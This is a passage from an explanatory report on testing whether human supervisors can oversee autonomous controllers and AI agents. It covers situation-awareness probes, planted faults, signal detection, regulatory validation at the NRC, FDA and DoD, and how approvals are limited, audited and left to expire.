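This test shows whether the engineer can predict what the controller will do when someone asks her to. It can't show whether she would have been paying attention during real operation, or whether she could have intervened in time.

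### Freezing the simulation

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it as how closely operators' perception and understanding of a plant match its actual condition, and how this influences their predictions. The engineer Mica Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure it.

The engineer runs the plant in a simulator. At a moment she can't predict, the tester freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks her a few questions. The simulation then resumes, and the tester repeats this several times. Afterward the tester compares her answers with the simulator's record of what was true at each freeze. The questions cover what she has perceived, what she thinks it means and what she expects to happen:

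| Question | Simulator's record | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What is the highest probe reading? | 22.4 °C | She hasn't looked recently, or she looked at the average |
| Is chiller 1 working normally? | No, it has lost a third of its capacity | She sees the readings but not what they mean |
| What will happen when the 3 p.m. job starts? | Chiller 2 will reach its limit and the hall will warm | She understands the present but can't project it forward |

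The second question would expose the kind of hidden fault that worried Bainbridge. The engineer doesn't have to remember the run afterward, when she would know how it ended.

But the freezes can change what they measure. An engineer who expects questions may start memorizing numbers, and one who has just answered a question about chiller 1 will watch it more closely. The tester can reduce this problem by drawing questions at random from the whole plant. A good score also doesn't guarantee a good response, because someone can know that the hall is about to overheat and still start the wrong machine. Some poor scores aren't a concern, because the engineer doesn't need to remember a pump speed if she knows where to find it.

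### Planting faults

To test detection and response together, the tester plants a fault in the simulator and lets the engineer deal with it. The tester records when the first sign appeared, when she noticed it, when she diagnosed the fault, what she did, and when the hall was safe again. These times can replace the guesses in the formula for whether she has enough time.

The tester should introduce the fault at its source, which Boeing's engineers failed to do when they tested pilots on the 737 MAX. At the cooling plant, the tester should break a simulated probe and let the alarms, forecast and controller respond to it, instead of only showing the engineer a high temperature.

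Some faults should set off no alarm, and some runs should contain no fault. The pass criterion can be the one the controller had to meet, with the same allowance for the simulator's error, so that the simulated hall never goes above 26.4 °C. The tester should apply it to every run rather than to the average, because 15 engineers could restore the cooling in five minutes on average while one of them takes 11 and lets the hall overheat.

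A test with planted faults covers only the faults that someone thought to plant. Unless the tester is careful, the engineers will also know to expect faults.

### Timing a handover

In a handover test, the engineer is busy with something else, such as the plans for another hall, when the controller disengages and an alarm signals her to take over. The test measures how long she takes to first act and how long she takes to get the hall under steady control.

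The time an engineer takes to act and the time she takes to regain control can differ widely. She might press a button after 40 seconds, find that she has started a chiller that is already at its limit, and need nine more minutes to steady the temperature. A tester who stops timing when she presses the button will record only the 40 seconds, which looks like an excellent result. The tester should also keep recording after the hall has cooled, because an engineer who is out of practice may overcorrect.

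The test should also cover the return to automatic control. If the engineer hands back control of the hall while the controller is still using readings from a broken probe, the fault begins again.

This test is easier than a planted fault because the alarm alerts the engineer to the problem. It measures how well she takes over when she knows she must. If the owner relies on her to notice when a controller is still running but wrong, the owner has to test that separately.

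### Telling a perceptive engineer from a nervous one

An engineer who takes over whenever a number flickers will catch every fault, so the tester also has to count her false alarms, the normal runs in which she takes over. Signal detection theory combines the rates of caught faults and false alarms into d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well she can tell a fault from normal running.

The theory assumes that everything she sees in a run adds up to one impression of how wrong things look. Ordinary runs produce a bell curve of impressions, and faulty runs produce a second bell curve of the same width, farther along the scale. She takes over when her impression passes a personal cutoff. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The tester calculates it from the two rates:

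d′ = z(share of faults detected) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is zero. An engineer who detects 80% of faults and raises false alarms in 10% of ordinary runs has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Someone who only guesses has a d′ of zero.

| Engineer | Faults detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
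| B | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |
| C | 95% | 40% | 1.9 |

Engineer C catches the most faults but is the worst at telling them from normal running. A and B are equally good at telling them apart, but B takes over more readily. The owner may prefer B, because an unnecessary takeover wastes some electricity while a missed fault can ruin the computers. To make A behave like B, the owner may only need to tell her to take over when in doubt. Improving her ability to tell faults from normal running (her d′) requires better displays or a better understanding of the controller.

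With 20 faulty runs and 20 ordinary ones, a d′ of 2.1 has a margin of error of about ±1. That is too wide to grade a single engineer, so the measure is better for comparing two displays or two courses across a group.

When faults are rare, the same rates lead to mostly unnecessary takeovers. If one shift in 200 has a fault and engineer A performs on each shift as she did in the test, then in 1,000 shifts she will catch four of the five faults and take over unnecessarily about 100 times, so around 96% of her takeovers will be mistakes. She may conclude that she is too quick to take over and start waiting longer, and her detection rate will then fall below the 80% that the owner is relying on.

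### What 15 participants can show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in 2016 on how manufacturers should show that people can use a medical device safely. The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as responding to an alarm that an insulin pump has stopped delivering insulin. At least 15 people from each group of users, such as patients and nurses, then carry out these tasks with the finished device in realistic simulated conditions. Before the test, they receive the same training as real users and then wait long enough to forget some of it.

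The FDA sets no pass rate. The manufacturer must investigate every error and near miss on a critical task, ask the participant what happened, and either change the design or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a sensible way to learn from a small test, but a manufacturer eager to sell the device may find it easy to blame the participant.

If all 15 participants in a test succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, because at that rate all 15 would succeed about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). If one participant fails, the limit rises to 28%. To show that fewer than 5% of users would fail, a manufacturer would need 59 participants and no failures.

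A test with 15 participants is much more likely to reveal common problems than rare ones. If a confusing screen misleads one user in five, there is a 96% chance that it will mislead at least one of the 15. If it misleads one in 20, the chance is only 54%.

If 15 shift engineers each catch the fault planted for them, the owner can rely on supervision to catch at least 82% of such faults. A controller that fails on one day in 1,000 could then still overheat the supervised hall about once in 5,500 days. That is a useful improvement, provided the real faults resemble the planted ones, but the owner can't assume that the engineers will catch every fault.

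A plant may have only five engineers. Testing all five shows how they did that day, but the owner still has to ask how they would do with other faults and on other nights, and whether the next person hired would do as well.

### Crews in nuclear control rooms

*Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2012), is the guide NRC staff use to assess how well control rooms suit the people who run them. Under the guide, a company applying for approval should put crews in a simulator and test whether the equipment, software, procedures and people together can run the plant safely.

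The participants should be like the people who will supervise the system, so they should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers. The company may not use its designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews it knows to be good. It trains participants until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. The people who run the test must never have worked on the design.

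The simulator has to match the control room, including its lighting, noise and data delays. It also has to include displays that the scenario doesn't require, because a nearby display can affect how people use the one they need. Crews face normal operation, accidents the plant was designed for and some that go beyond its design. The company has to test the smallest permitted crew, larger crews and shift changes.

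The NRC distinguishes pass/fail measures, which determine whether the design is validated, from diagnostic measures, which help explain what went wrong. The company has to classify each measure in advance, set a criterion for it and explain the basis for that criterion. The basis can be an engineering requirement, the performance of one or more existing systems, or expert judgment. For the cooling plant, "the hall stays at or below 26.4 °C" would be a pass/fail criterion, while the number of screens the engineer opened would be a diagnostic measure. The company has to resolve every problem that a pass/fail measure reveals before the design is accepted, and should normally check each fix with the same kind of test that found the problem.

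Simulator tests are also meant to check what the plant's safety analysis assumes about people. If the analysis counts on operators to diagnose a certain accident and respond correctly, crews have to show in the simulator that they can. Boeing would have benefited from similar tests of its assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

NuScale Power, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, used tests like these to argue that six operators could run 12 reactors from one control room. Existing rules required a licensed operator at the controls of each fueled reactor, and the official staffing table didn't cover more than two reactors per room. According to Nuclear Engineering International, two crews each worked through three demanding scenarios in August 2016 while licensed operators and human factors engineers watched. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission audited one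 of the two weeks of testing.

A larger validation followed in 2018. No such plant existed, so NuScale couldn't recruit crews who had run one. It hired 22 people, some recent graduates and others former navy or commercial reactor operators, trained them for five and a half months, and then tested them for two months.

According to the NRC, NuScale also tested a crew of three after reviewing its first trials. NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) includes the NRC's evaluation of the proposal for a three-person crew, which also dropped the shift technical advisor, an engineering expert the NRC had required on duty since the Three Mile Island accident. NRC staff assessed whether three people could handle the most demanding tasks while doing several things at once. The tests used a simulator of all 12 reactors and measured the operators' task performance, workload and situation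 awareness. The staff accepted the plan, with conditions, in May 2021.

The 2016 trials had too few crews to support a statistical claim. Even if both crews passed everything, the failure rate among crews in general could still be as high as 78%. Counting all six runs separately lowers that limit to 39%, but the runs aren't independent, since each crew did three of them. The case for six operators therefore had to rest mostly on the choice of scenarios. If these were the hardest situations the plant could produce, crews that managed them should manage the rest. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the company's ability to predict what will be hard.

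For a later NuScale design, NRC staff endorsed the process for designing the control room before the human factors work was complete, leaving later checks to confirm that operators could keep the plant safe. The owner of the computer hall could likewise approve a supplier's plan for testing engineers before the tests are run, as long as nobody treats that approval as evidence that the engineers understand the system.

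### What the Pentagon asks its testers to evaluate

The DoD manual of December 2024 requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions and react to unexpected behavior. Testers must also evaluate the instructions and other resources users receive.

Prediction tests and planted faults would provide much of this evidence, but the manual lets testers choose their methods and sets no number of participants or pass mark. It does require a strategy for evaluating how people and the system work together, and it calls for simulation to help test rare and dangerous conditions.

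The manual also asks testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This is a weak criterion by itself, because a user can be very confident in a bad system. Testers would learn more by checking whether users' confidence falls in the conditions where the system does badly.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it would not cover a controller like the one Hobbs and colleagues tested in orbit, or an agent built on a language model. Users may find such systems especially hard to predict. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, still listed the December 2024 version of the manual and showed no changes to it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, but that guidebook is for developmental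 testing.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A supplier may offer to have the controller explain each plan. The owner can test whether this helps by giving two groups of engineers the same plans, some of them bad, and showing the explanations to only one group. Here is a result the owner might get:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans rejected | 80% | 60% |
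| Good plans rejected | 10% | 3% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Correct verdicts if one plan in 20 is bad | 90% | 95% |

With explanations, the engineers approve more plans, both good and bad. They now miss twice as many bad plans and are no better at telling good plans from bad ones. The supplier could truthfully report that explanations raised the engineers' accuracy from 90% to 95%, but accuracy rose only because most of the plans were good.

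This pattern could plausibly occur, given the research on explanations and over-reliance that Richard and colleagues cite. Clearer wording may not help either, as Siu and colleagues found with formal specifications.

An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the plan quicker to check. "Starting chiller 2 to meet expected load" gives the engineer nothing to check. If the screen shows the expected load next to the combined capacity of the running chillers, she can see at once whether the plan leaves a reserve. The tester should also include plans with a convincing explanation based on a wrong forecast, because those are the faulty plans she is most likely to approve.

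### Reviewing what an AI agent has done

Organizations often have a person approve an AI agent's work and count this as a safeguard. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that must itself be validated. It rates an agent's risk before giving any credit for review. For example, an agent that compares clinical trial designs starts with a risk rating of "very high", the second highest of five, even though people approve its assumptions and the final design.

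The rating is a score for autonomy multiplied by factors for how hard the agent's work is to reverse, how hard it is to follow and how much it could affect patients. The numbers are only illustrative, and with a narrower set of factors the same agent drops to "high". Whatever the numbers, an organization that lowers an agent's risk rating because a person checks its work is assuming that the person catches mistakes.

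Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. The timing of the review also matters. One of their agents ranks hospitals as trial sites. If it drops the data on which hospitals have room for more patients, the ranking may still look sensible, and a reviewer who sees only the ranking can't tell that anything is missing. Reviewing only the agent's plan at the start would miss any errors it makes after the plan is approved.

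A tester could plant this error and show 15 reviewers only the ranking, while another 15 also see which sources the agent used and how old the data are. If three people in the first group notice the missing data and 12 in the second do, the main problem is the screen, and telling reviewers to be more careful won't fix it. The reviewers should work at their real pace. Someone who has to approve 100 actions an hour has 36 seconds for each, so a test that allows five minutes won't show how well they catch errors on the job.

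The tester should also have reviewers try to stop the agent halfway through a long task, and check that everything it has started, including any subagents, stops too. Otherwise, a reviewer could spot an error and still be unable to halt the work.

*VITAL* draws on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. Many of its authors work for companies that develop drugs or sell technology and services to drug developers. Its four worked examples describe the evidence each use would need, but they don't measure how often reviewers caught an error. Park and colleagues' observations of software developers also don't show what share of an agent's mistakes the developers miss.

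### Participants who expect a fault

An engineer who is being tested in a simulator will suspect that something is about to break. She will be more alert than on a quiet night at work, so her results will be better than her usual performance. O'Hara and colleagues warn in their guide that participants may try to excel because they know someone is watching, and that testers may unintentionally give them hints.

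This objection is sound, but it weakens a pass more than a failure. An engineer who misses a fault when she is expecting one will probably miss it on a quiet night too, so a failure is still strong evidence. The owner should treat a pass as the best the engineer is likely to do. The guide also recommends allowing a margin when interpreting results, because performance may vary more in real operation than in the test.

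Testers can make the simulation more like the job by letting three uneventful hours pass before the fault, running whole shifts in which nothing happens, giving the engineer her usual paperwork, and holding the test at 3 a.m. This takes a lot of simulator time for each fault, and she still knows she is in a simulator.

The alternative is to plant rare, unannounced test faults during real operation. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. At the cooling plant, the engineer's screen could show signs of a failing chiller while the plant runs normally. Once she responds or a time limit passes, a message would tell her that it was a test.

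The false readings must appear only on the engineer's screen, so that the controller, the monitor and the backup still work from the true ones. The system must also intercept her commands until the test is over, because starting another chiller while a technician is working on it could injure the technician. If a genuine fault occurs during the test, the system must end the test at once and show her the true readings. A second person should know about each test. The owner should allow no tests during maintenance or in very hot weather, although this leaves the engineer untested in some of the conditions where the owner needs her most.

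Deciding how often to test is harder. If five engineers each get one test fault a month, the owner collects 60 results a year. If the engineers catch them all, that is just enough to claim that the team misses fewer than 5% of such faults, although results from the same five people aren't fully independent. But if a real fault occurs only once in three years, the team will see 180 test faults for every real one, and the engineers may start to assume that any warning is a test and delay their response. With one test per engineer per year, there would be only 15 test faults for each real one, but the owner would need 12 years to collect the same evidence.

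The engineers should know that unannounced tests take place, how the owner uses the results, and that missing a fault leads to practice, not punishment. Otherwise they have a reason to warn each other when a test is under way and to hide real mistakes.

Frequent tests also keep the engineers alert and in practice, so the results apply to engineers who are tested every month. If the owner sees good results and cancels the program to save money, the detection rate may fall.

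## Who grants autonomy, on what conditions, and when it lapses

At the end of the trials, the owner of the computer hall knows that the controller ran for 2,995 simulated days without a failure, the backup chiller took effect within three minutes every time, and all five shift engineers caught the fault planted for them. Somebody still has to decide whether the controller may run the hall tonight.

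### From test results to a decision

The assurance case connects those results to the claim the owner wants to rely on. The person deciding should look first for weak points in that connection. Suppose the engineers ran the heater tests in spring, when the outdoor air never passed 25 °C, but the supplier wants approval up to 30 °C. Only the simulator then supports approval above 25 °C.

The case also has to state the remaining risk in terms someone can weigh. The simulated days support a failure rate of at most one day in 1,000. Five engineers each caught one planted fault, but a sample that small only shows, at 95% confidence, that engineers would miss no more than 45% of such faults (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If real faults resemble the planted ones, these two limits together mean the hall would overheat at most about once in 2,200 days, or six years, not counting the backup chiller. The owner can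 compare that risk with the price of the computers and the electricity the controller would save.

It helps if one named person accepts this risk, because the members of a committee can each assume that someone else has read the evidence. That person needs the power to refuse and should be answerable for what happens in the hall afterward. The supplier's project manager is a poor choice, and so is anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date.

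The official can refuse, approve the controller for everything the supplier asked for, or approve it within narrower limits. A refusal is more useful if the official says what evidence would change the answer. A limited approval can be a sensible response to a gap in the evidence, but it can also be a way to avoid saying no. A limit helps only if it keeps the controller out of the situations that cause the doubt. If the doubt is about August heat, the official can restrict the controller to cooler weather. That restriction achieves little if the problem is a sensor filter that sometimes discards correct readings, because the filter will do so in any weather.

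### An approval record for the cooling plant

Here is what a limited approval might look like:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Controller version 4.2, with its forecast model and settings frozen |
| Authority | May start, stop and adjust pumps and chillers. May not change alarms, the monitor or its own limits |
| Operating domain | Outdoor air from 5 to 25 °C, heat load up to 80% of the design limit, at least two working chillers, no maintenance on pipes or chillers |
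| Supervisor's duties | Watches this hall only. Takes over when any condition of the domain fails. Has passed the planted-fault and handover tests in the last six months |
| Stop conditions | The monitor reads 24.7 °C, the controller misses a decision, the monitor or backup is out of service, or no qualified engineer is on duty |
| After a stop | The controller stays off until an engineer finds the cause. A second unexplained stop within 30 days suspends the approval |
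| Known gaps | No real runs above 25 °C outdoors. The monitor can't detect a water leak |
| Expiry | Six months after signature, or at once if a change listed below occurs |
| Changes that require retesting | New software, sensors, chillers, data feeds or tenants, and any change to staffing or alarms |
| Who accepts the risk | The operations director, by name. The lead engineer's objection to night running is attached |

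The monitor's 24.7 °C is the switching point calculated earlier for the six-minute requirement. The entry for known gaps is for whoever renews the approval, since that person may not have seen the original tests.

On a warm afternoon, the outdoor air could cross the operating domain's 25 °C boundary several times, and each crossing would mean a handover between the controller and the engineer. To limit repeated handovers, the owner could require the controller to hand over at 25 °C and let it resume only after the air has stayed below 23 °C for an hour. The engineer also needs warning before she takes over. If the air is warming by 2 °C an hour, an alert at 24 °C gives her half an hour to look over the plant.

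### Licenses that widen as evidence accumulates

The owner will probably want to extend the limited approval later. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to organize such extensions. They wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US Air Force's research laboratory, which was interested in systems that keep learning after they enter service.

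Tate and colleagues suggest licensing autonomous systems in the way that drivers are licensed. A driver's license lets someone operate certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes, and a motorcycle or a bus needs a separate one. The issuing authority looks at evidence such as the applicant's age, training and road test, and wants enough assurance for the purpose, not proof beyond all doubt. A license for an autonomous system would cover specified missions in specified environments under a specified way of operating, and would often apply to a team of people and machines. Each license would rest on a set of "dependability cases", which are like assurance cases but can cover any quality users need, such as security or effectiveness.

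One example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off its path and make its speed estimates less accurate, so collisions become more likely near trees, buildings and utility poles. The licensing authority might first license the drone for light winds over flat terrain. It might then allow either heavier winds or obstructed terrain, but not both together, before granting a general license.

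It is easy to overlook that separate licenses for two conditions don't cover both at once. Suppose a cooling controller has one license for hot days and another for days when a chiller is out for maintenance. Neither covers a hot day with a chiller out, when the hall has the least cooling to spare. Five conditions that can each be easy or hard produce 32 combinations, and the owner needs either evidence for each combination or an argument that some conditions can't make each other worse.

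A system can enter service once its license covers enough to be useful. Tate and colleagues want data from that service to support wider licenses, so that testing continues while the system is in use. Such data works well for finding faults within the licensed conditions. But a drone licensed only for fair weather, like the cooling controller in its narrow trials, never encounters the harder cases, so each extension still needs its own trial.

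For systems that learn, they recommend regular relicensing, plus a recall if a monitor detects the system's decisions drifting from the testers' standard of good behavior. If the new license is narrower than the old one, it may be possible to reset the system to the state in which it entered service.

The comparison with drivers has limits. A road test can be short because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in sunshine will very likely recognize one in the rain, but a machine that passes the same test may not. A software flaw also affects more vehicles than a driver's flaw does, because every vehicle running that version has it. The framework was only a proposal, and its authors acknowledged that the literature offered few concrete methods for combining licenses for parts of a system into a license for the whole. They thought testing methods in 2016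 weren't good enough to justify putting learning systems into service.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the same idea to AI agents. It lists "validated deployment" among ten principles for managing their risks, which draw on a meeting held in May and input from leading developers. The principle's name implies that an agent must be validated before it is put into use. The list places this principle under testing and deployment, and places runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight under operation. An organization that follows the list therefore can't rely on oversight during operation as a reason to skip validation.

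Bengio and colleagues also write that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable, because developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects share responsibility. A model developer's test report therefore can't replace the hall owner's own validation, since the developer doesn't know which tools and accounts the owner will connect. The ten principles also differ in maturity, and those concerning groups of agents are still being researched.

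### What the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, sets a formal approval procedure for weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

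Before fielding, the officials have to verify, among other things, that:

- training, procedures and controls have been shown to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",
- tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do,
- trained operators can readily understand the weapon and know how to turn it on and off,
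- a monitoring regime can identify changes in the surroundings, the data inputs or the use of the weapon that could contribute to failures, and
- a legal review is complete.

They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The directive separately requires testing after any change to make sure that critical safety features still work. These requirements are in tension because a fast correction leaves little time for the test that its safety depends on.

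The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that human judgment over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, however, a defense official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts this, unless "in the loop" includes someone who only decided to switch the weapon on.

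Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, although Congress must now be notified of each waiver. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed systems or to autonomous tools for cyber operations.

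An approval under the directive has no fixed expiry date. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, change enough to fall outside the original approval. The list is sensible, but someone has to notice the change and decide that it is substantial.

On 5 June 2026, in The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published an update, though one could exist that drew no public attention. The law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress should learn of an update even if the public doesn't. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon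 official, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work.

### Who checks the evidence

An official who approves a system can't repeat the tests, so the decision depends on the people who ran or reviewed them. A reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others, depending on who chose and paid the reviewer, who selected the evidence, and whether the reviewer can report bad news without being penalized.

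Aurora Innovation runs driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. According to Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the engineering firm Edge Case spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case, the argument and evidence that its trucks are safe. Edge Case compared the structure of the whole case and a representative sample of the evidence with federal guidance and industry standards. It found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

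Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Aurora disclosed this and said that he had no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. That may well be true, but Edge Case's auditors presumably knew that a director of their firm ran the company they were auditing, and this could have influenced them even if he said nothing. A skeptical reader would want a second reviewer with no such connection, or at least the full report.

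The finding also covers only the quality of the argument and its upkeep, and a well-structured argument can contain a false premise. Auditors who sample the evidence can also miss serious errors. If the cooling plant's assurance case cites 500 pieces of evidence, exactly one of them is badly wrong, and an auditor checks 50 at random, the auditor has a 90% chance of missing the bad one. It would be better to check every item the main claim depends on and sample only the rest.

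The Pentagon's operational test office has the legal independence that a hired auditor lacks, but it also needs enough staff. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to the office on the grounds that some of its functions were redundant or not required by law. GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programs on its list in 2025. The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A stopped support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

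The staff said this raises the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in saying so, since the cuts were to their own office. GAO's summary cites no weapon where this has happened, though undocumented shortcomings are hard to cite. Staff also worried that the armed services could avoid some operational tests by using a faster acquisition route called the middle tier. GAO asked whether the office needs an explicit requirement to oversee such programs.

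The cuts directly affect autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 relies on this office to set standards for realistic tests and for collecting data after fielding. The office also helps arrange the monitoring that is supposed to show when a weapon needs more testing. If nobody has time for this work, the directive's conditions will still formally apply, but approvals will go out of date unnoticed.

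Congress may also change who runs the tests. A Senate committee's defense bill would create a robotics command with its own budget and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The House had no matching provision. Testers inside such a command would understand the systems well, but they would report to a commander whose success depends on fielding those systems, so it would matter a good deal whether an outside office still reviewed their work.

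### The cost of waiting

Independent review takes time, and people can be harmed while they wait for a better system. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 that waiting for near-perfect driverless cars can lead to more deaths, because human drivers keep causing fatal crashes in the meantime.

The cooling plant shows when this argument works. Suppose the engineers, running the hall by hand, miss the acceptance criterion on one day in 500, or 0.73 days a year. The owner is 90% sure that the controller would miss it on only one day in 1,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious flaw would make it miss on one day in 50. The owner should expect about 1.06 missed days a year with the controller, because the flaw, though unlikely, would cause so many more of them. Waiting is the better choice, even though the controller is probably better than the engineers.

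Suppose the controller runs for 150 days without a failure in realistic trials where its mistakes can do no harm. A flawed controller would have only a 5% chance of doing that. The owner can now be more than 99% sure that the controller is sound and should expect about 0.41 failed days a year from it. Each further year of waiting adds about a third of a failed day, so demanding perfection makes the hall less safe.

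The argument against delay assumes that the new system is already better than what it replaces, or is unlikely to be much worse. Those who favor waiting assume that the extra time will produce evidence, which sometimes it won't. For example, a company can hardly drive the number of miles Kalra and Paddock calculated without using public roads. If the evidence can come only from use, a limited approval is better than an indefinite wait.

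Another objection to the argument about cars is that an early series of crashes could turn the public against a technology that would have saved lives later. The people harmed may also be pedestrians who never agreed to the experiment, and they may not be the people who would have died otherwise. Many people will care a lot about who is harmed, though someone who counts only total deaths will not.

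A Pentagon memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 applies the argument against delay to counter-drone defenses. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers such systems in general, autonomous or not. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected copy dated 5 November instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force.

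According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release that appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, a requester notifies the secretary's office if an authority doesn't act on a request within 30 days. When testing shows low or manageable risk, officials are to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo doesn't authorize anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

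Some of this is well justified. Officials will be blamed if a system they approved hurts someone, but usually not if a system they refused would have stopped an attack. Recording refusals corrects that imbalance. The interim approvals also resemble the limited approval for the cooling plant.

The release requires a written rationale for denials but mentions no such requirement for approvals. If officials must justify refusals in writing and report them to a task force, but needn't do either for approvals, some will approve systems they have doubts about. The rule on repeated reviews also depends on someone recognizing a material change. A jammer that was safe at a desert base may interfere with aircraft when used the same way at a base beside a civilian airport, and a reviewer who looks only at the equipment would miss that change.

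Adopting autonomous weapons quickly may also help an enemy. In a letter about the update to Directive 3000.09, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the Pentagon is balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate these systems to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. A weapon that works well against ordinary drones could still be easy to trick, and a quick test wouldn't reveal this unless a clever opponent tried to trick it.

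The disagreement is partly about facts. Drones over American bases are a present danger, so waiting is very risky, and a short interim approval for a well-tested system is easy to defend. At the cooling plant, engineers already keep the hall cool, so the owner loses little by waiting another month for a heater test.

### How an approval goes out of date

A new software version is an obvious reason to test again. An approval can also stop being valid while the software stays exactly the same:

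| What changed | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A neighbor builds a wall that traps the chillers' warm exhaust air | Heater runs in the real hall on a warm day |
| Tools and data | A weather service starts sending hourly averages instead of current temperatures | An end-to-end test with the live feed |
| Stored memory | A maintenance agent's notes tell it to avoid chiller 2, months after the repair | A standard set of tasks, run with the current memory |
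| Staff | Three of the five tested engineers have left, or one engineer now watches three halls | Planted faults and handovers with the new arrangement |

Nobody issued a release in any of these cases, so a rule requiring a retest after every update would miss all of them. The owner can catch some by comparing the tools, permissions, data formats and staff list each week with those in the approval record. A change in memory is harder to judge because an agent may add notes every day, and most of them are harmless. The owner could run the agent on the same 50 test tasks each week, using a copy of its memory and no connection to the real plant, and investigate if its results get worse. If the agent doesn't need to remember anything between jobs, restoring the approved memory after each one is simpler.

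No list of changes that invalidate an approval will be complete, so approvals need an expiry date. Suppose an unlisted change invalidates the approval once every two years on average, nobody notices it at the time, and every renewal review finds and corrects it. The controller would run on an invalid approval about 21% of the time with yearly reviews and 6% with quarterly reviews. Both figures are optimistic because real reviews miss some changes, but the owner can still use them to choose an expiry date. A plant with stable equipment and staff can renew less often than one where tenants change frequently.

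At renewal, the reviewer should identify which parts of the assurance case depended on what changed, and repeat only the tests behind those parts. If only the staff has changed, for example, the simulated days still count.

Someone also has to be responsible for monitoring the system after deployment. GAO surveyed ten officials who were building AI tools and weapons for the Pentagon, and three didn't know whether their projects would be continuously monitored once deployed, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the share may not hold for the rest. It is still better to settle the question before fielding, because an approval can't be withdrawn over a broken condition if nobody is checking whether the condition is met.

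An expiry date also means little if the owner can't do without the system. Suppose the owner has cut the night shift because the controller was doing well, and the approval runs out on a Friday with the retests unfinished. Nobody left can run the chillers by hand over the weekend. The operations director will extend the approval whatever the evidence looks like, and will probably do the same the next time. To be able to let the approval lapse, the owner has to keep enough trained engineers to run the hall without the controller, and should subtract their wages from the savings before deciding whether autonomy is worthwhile.
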